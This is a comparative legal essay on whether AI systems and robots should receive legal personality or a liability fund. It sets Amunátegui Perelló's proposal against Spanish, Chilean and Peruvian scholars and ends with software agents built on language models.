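Like Amunátegui Perelló, legal scholars in Chile, Peru and Spain mostly discuss the status of AI systems because somebody has to pay when a system causes harm. They also generally accept, as he does, that the systems are things under current law. They disagree about whether legislators should change that.

Those who favor legal personality for robots describe themselves as a minority. The Spanish jurist Barrio Andrés writes in *De Nuevo Sobre la Persona Robótica* (2024) that the dominant opinion in Spain and elsewhere treats robots only as objects, and that he is one of the few authors to defend the opposite view. In *Humanize or personify?* (2024), Guillermo Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla likewise writes that most legal scholars consider robots things and think they should not become persons in the future.

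Amunátegui Perelló cites one scholar from this literature, the Peruvian Ana Karin Chávez Valdivia, for the case in favour of a new status. He does not draw the other comparisons in this section himself, and neither Barrio Andrés nor the main critics cite him, although three of those critics teach at Chilean universities.

### The robot as a person

Chávez Valdivia (2020), in *Rediseñando la titularidad de las obras*, asks who owns what an AI system creates, as Amunátegui Perelló does in his 2021 article. She also proposes a specific legal personality for robots. She bases part of her case on how people respond to machines, citing experiments by the psychologist Peter Kahn. His subjects did not think of robots as alive, but they did not treat them as mere objects either, and they found it hard to make the robots uncomfortable. She expects our habit of seeing human traits in robots to play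 a large part in any law that protects them, including a law on their personality.

Amunátegui Perelló can use her conclusion but not much of this reasoning. He wants a status that protects the people whom AI systems harm, while she hopes that coexistence will also benefit the androids. His test for fundamental rights is whether a being can suffer, and our reluctance to upset a robot is evidence about our feelings rather than the robot's. A status based on sympathy would also tend to favour machines with faces, and a program that forecasts the price of copper would get no status however much damage it did.

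Barrio Andrés, a legal counsel at Spain's Council of State, first argued for electronic personality in 2018. His "robotic person" is a tool for dealing with liability, commerce and taxation. The most advanced systems would have at least obligations and some kind of legal personality, and perhaps also rights (mainly over property) and standing in court. Each would receive a unique identifier, an entry in a register and insurance for damage to third parties when it went on the market. He leaves open who would finance the insurance but notes that this choice decides who bears the cost of accidents. Amunátegui Perelló also leaves open who would finance his fund.

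Barrio Andrés and Amunátegui Perelló both include software without a body, and neither wants to give machines the rights of human beings. But Barrio Andrés starts from the premise that a robot must be a person before it can be liable, whereas Amunátegui Perelló starts from the assets and looks for a legal form to hold them. Barrio Andrés also thinks the law could let a robot pay tax and acquire intellectual property as an author. Amunátegui Perelló leaves the economic value to the owner or user, and authors' moral rights to human beings.

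Barrio Andrés points out that until 1975 married women in Spain could not perform legal acts without their husbands' consent, which he uses to show that the content of legal personality changes with time. He also mentions slavery, the New Zealand river that has legal personality and a Hindu idol that counts as a person. These examples show that legislators could create a robotic person, but they are weaker as reasons for doing so. The old rule wronged married women, and nobody has shown that the present rule wrongs a robot. That leaves the argument that a robotic person would be useful, and the comparison with car insurance counts against his robotic person as much as against Amunátegui Perelló's fund.

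### The robot as a foundation

Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla's proposal, which opens the volume *Persona y personalidad robótica en derecho privado*, edited by Yáñez Vivero and Calaza López, is probably the closest to Amunátegui Perelló's. Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla accepts that robots are things today, but suggests that in the near future they could have the personality of a foundation, as a way of settling who is liable for the damage they cause. In a passage that Pérez Escolar quotes, he describes this as a step from a computing artifice to a legal one, and it would not require anyone to believe that the robot thinks.

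A foundation suits the purpose because it has no members. A board administers its property, and in Spain a public authority supervises the board. If a delivery robot burned down a bakery, the baker would claim against the foundation, and the board would pay from the foundation's property. Using a foundation fills two gaps in Amunátegui Perelló's suggestion, because a foundation needs someone to provide its first assets and someone to manage them, but the fund could still be too small.

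Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla finds a precedent for robot personality in the Mar Menor, a saltwater lagoon in south-eastern Spain that the legislature made a legal person in 2022. He thinks its structure resembles a foundation's, because the law personifies a thing and gives it three bodies to look after it: a committee of representatives, a commission of "guardians" and a scientific committee. The comparison holds for who acts for the thing, but not for why it has legal personality, since a robot would get it so that people could collect money from the robot, while the lagoon got it for its own protection.

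Pérez Escolar argues that AI systems cannot be assimilated to foundations. Article 34 of the Spanish Constitution recognises the right to create foundations for purposes of general interest, and the Constitutional Court held in 2005 that this excludes serving private interests by making a profit. AI systems, she argues, are products that businesses make for economic ends. Cerdeira Bravo de Mansilla answers that having assets to compensate victims is itself the purpose of general interest. Pérez Escolar replies that the purpose must be social in its own right, since otherwise almost anything would qualify.

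She seems right about Spain. A fund attached to one company's delivery robots would mostly pay that company's accident bills, which is not what the framers of the Constitution had in mind. Chile also requires a foundation to have a purpose of general interest, but the requirement is easier to change there because it is in the Civil Code, which an ordinary statute can amend. Amunátegui Perelló's sentence doesn't mention foundations, though, and an inheritance needs no public purpose.

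### A debtor without property

Katherine González Navarro, who teaches civil law at the Universidad de Santiago, examines whether the European Parliament's concept of an electronic person fits the Chilean Civil Code, and concludes that it doesn't. Her chapter appears in *V Jornadas de Profesoras de derecho privado* (Rodríguez Alfaro, Illanes Valdés and Montecinos Tota, 2025).

She reads the 2017 resolution as giving an electronic person duties but no rights, whereas a person in Chilean law is an entity that can acquire both. There is also a practical problem, which the Commission's expert group had identified in 2019. Under article 2465, a creditor can pursue the debtor's present and future property, but a robot has none.

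This is a good objection to an electronic person without assets, but it hardly applies to Amunátegui Perelló, whose proposal begins with the fund. The column gives no reason why the entity could not own money. If anything, González Navarro gives a reason to prefer Amunátegui Perelló's version to the Parliament's.

She also thinks the law could overcome this difficulty by letting robots own the intellectual property in what they create, so that they could build up their own assets and answer for damage. She adds that the bar to robots having rights is legal, so legislators can remove it. The two Chileans disagree about who should receive the earnings from robots' creations, since Amunátegui Perelló's fruits rule gives them to the owner or user.

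González Navarro is more suspicious in her conclusion. She thinks the real motive for electronic personality is economic, to free manufacturers from liability, and that behind every intelligent robot is at least the person who configured the information it learns from. In her view, the new status would make sense only for entities that we recognise as not wholly subject to human will. Amunátegui Perelló sets no such condition. He also does not say whether manufacturers and owners would remain liable, so her suspicion is fair to raise with him, but it does not prove that he wants to protect them.

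### Do rights and duties presuppose freedom?

Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera (2024), in *Personalidad electrónica de 'robots inteligentes' como técnica para la reparación de daños*, object in principle to legal personality for AI systems. They argue that rights and duties presuppose freedom and that only human beings are free, so only human beings are fit by nature to hold them.

They recognize that companies are a strong objection to this, since nobody doubts that companies have rights and duties. They answer that a company is a real association of human beings, whose dealings with one another have legal significance before any legislator grants it. The law calls the company a person by analogy, and they consider the analogy sound because a company is made up of people. They find the distance between a person and a machine immeasurable.

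Amunátegui Perelló agrees with Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera that machines have no will. They infer that an entity without a will cannot owe anything, while he infers that lawyers need another way to make sure victims are paid.

Their argument depends on which theory of the legal person one accepts, a dispute that Barrio Andrés also describes before reaching the opposite conclusion. Savigny held that legal persons were fictions the law created for practical needs. Another German jurist, Otto von Gierke, held that an association had a real will of its own, distinct from the wills of its members. Under Gierke's theory, a robot's fund seems a poor candidate for legal personality because there is no group whose will it could express. Under Savigny's, the legislator needs only a good reason to make the fund a legal person.

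Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera believe civil-law scholarship has moved past the purely technical idea of a person. After 1945, they say, human rights treaties tied the word to the human being again. Their strongest support among the treaties is the provision in the American Convention on Human Rights that "person" means every human being. But that provision opens with the words "for the purposes of this Convention", so it doesn't define persons for the law of companies or of damages. And the Chilean Code still defines a legal person as a fictitious one. They may well be right about where scholars now stand, but a Chilean legislator would be working with a text closer to Savigny.

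They also differ from Amunátegui Perelló over Roman slaves, whom they say Gaius treated as persons and not as things. Gaius in fact treated them as both, since he also discusses slaves in his first book, on persons. Pérez Escolar makes the more useful point that Roman law never treated slaves entirely as things, because they were human. This limits what the comparison with slaves can show about machines, but it is still adequate for Amunátegui Perelló's narrower point about fruits.

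### What would personality add?

One can reject the argument from freedom and still think the new status is unnecessary, as Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera also say. Following the German jurist Martin Ebers, they report that, in the "probably dominant" legal opinion, civil law is ready to deal with these questions. Ebers published that assessment in 2016, before the Parliament adopted its resolution. He argued that a self-driving car decides neither whether to set off nor where to go, so a court can always attribute what it does to a person.

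Their own discussion suggests that existing law needs some additions. They concede that the foreseeability of the harm remains unresolved, and they favour supplementary rules requiring manufacturers to monitor the robot, build in emergency brakes, and provide continuing support and maintenance. A manufacturer who broke one of these rules would be negligent, or the product would count as defective. This would be quite valuable to the baker, who could point to a missing brake without having to explain how the robot reached its decision. The rules also address when anyone owes the baker money, which Amunátegui Perelló's fund leaves open.

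Pérez Escolar argues from the purpose of legal personality. She regards granting it to non-humans as an exception to the rule that personality is acquired at birth, and thinks legislators should do so only to meet a real need that individuals cannot meet alone. Companies and foundations met such needs, but she sees no such need in AI liability, because product liability and compulsory insurance can provide compensation, and a new legal person would let those who profit from a system avoid paying for the damage.

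The Spanish Constitutional Court has not treated necessity as a limit on the legislature, at least in environmental matters. In November 2024 it upheld the Mar Menor statute, with five judges dissenting, and held that the legislature could choose legal personality even though other tools might have worked as well. Pérez Escolar sides with the dissenters. After that judgment, her point is better read as advice to legislators than as a binding rule. The advice still has force, because Amunátegui Perelló has not explained what his fund would do that insurance could not.

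She also worries that giving AI systems the status would lead to giving them rights. Spain made companies criminally liable in 2010, and in 2021 the European Court of Human Rights recognised that a hospital's reputation deserved protection. In her view, it would not be a large step from there to giving an AI system a right to honour. Amunátegui Perelló wants the same result, and her examples are a further reason for a statute to exclude such rights expressly.

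In *Derechos fundamentales y personalidad jurídica de los robots*, Méndez Serrano (2024), a jurist at the University of Granada, traces the tendency to grant robots personality to the need to hold them liable in civil law. She attributes that need partly to systems that learn on their own and partly to the biases that creators bring to their algorithms. According to Pérez Escolar, she considers the supposed necessity a fallacy and puts protecting people's fundamental rights before repairing damage.

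That order of priorities differs from Amunátegui Perelló's. A fund pays after the harm is done, which suits a burnt bakery fairly well because money can rebuild it. But if a hiring program rejects every applicant over fifty, compensation is a poor substitute for the jobs, and many of the applicants would never learn that they had a claim. The fund can therefore be only part of an answer to his own question about algorithms that discriminate.

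### Does the status need human beings behind it?

The critics' most direct challenge to a company-like status is that a company has people behind it, an argument also made in the 2018 open letter. González Navarro writes that legal persons express their will through a body of individuals, whereas a robot has only technology behind it. Pérez Escolar cites a 2017 opinion of the European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, which rejected the comparison with limited companies because a natural person is always ultimately responsible. That claim is too strong, since shareholders ordinarily don't have to pay a limited company's debts themselves.

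None of these critics discusses the unaccepted inheritance, which is a pity, because it separates several things that "people behind it" might mean.

If the phrase means members, legal personality doesn't require them. A foundation has none, and neither does an estate that no heir has accepted. Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera themselves quote the Italian jurist Francesco Ferrara, who came to believe that what underlies a legal person varies and fits no single scheme. They also apply the Latin phrase *personae vice fungitur* ("it serves in place of a person"), which Florentinus used of an inheritance, to bodies that perform functions like those of human beings.

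González Navarro's point is mainly about the need for someone to act, and the comparison with an inheritance helps here too, because an estate has a curator. A statute could provide one for a robot's fund, to pay claims and defend lawsuits. The robot would not need a will of its own, because its acts would be events for which the fund pays, like the fall of a roof tile.

This works for accidents, but contracts are harder. If the robot orders ten tonnes of flour, someone has to decide whether the order binds the fund. Requiring a curator to approve every order would defeat the purpose of a machine that acts alone. The legislator could make such orders binding up to a fixed sum, but could not take that rule from the law of inheritance.

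A critic could still point out that an estate is a human affair. Somebody died and left it, somebody will inherit it, and the law keeps it going only in the meantime. This makes the inheritance a weak precedent for a permanent entity that exists for its own sake, but Amunátegui Perelló's fund would not be such an entity. People would pay into it, a person could manage it, and injured people would draw on it. The inheritance is therefore a fairly good answer to the objection if the fund is the debtor. It is a much weaker answer if the machine itself owes the money, and on that point Carbajales and Henríquez Herrera have the stronger argument.

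### Agents built on language models

González Navarro thought in 2025 that robots of the kind the Parliament described were still a couple of decades away. In June 2026, the Peruvian scholar Fernando Ramos-Zaga proposed his separate pool of assets for agents built on language models, which act on their own and need no body.

Such agents make Ebers's 2016 reassurance less convincing. The user of a self-driving car chooses the destination, but a user who tells an agent to find a cheaper supplier chooses only an aim, and the agent may pick the firm, negotiate and place the order. If the order causes a loss, the developer, the company that deployed the agent and the user can each blame the others. A fund would let the victim collect before that dispute is resolved, and to that extent these agents strengthen the case for one.

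It doesn't obviously strengthen the case for making the agent a person. A delivery robot is a single object that somebody can stamp with a number, but a company can run a thousand copies of a software agent in the morning and delete them in the afternoon. It is unclear whether the law should then treat the copies as one debtor or a thousand. A fund for each copy would be either tiny or very expensive. It would be simpler to require the company that deploys the agents, which is already a legal person, to set money aside for all of them.
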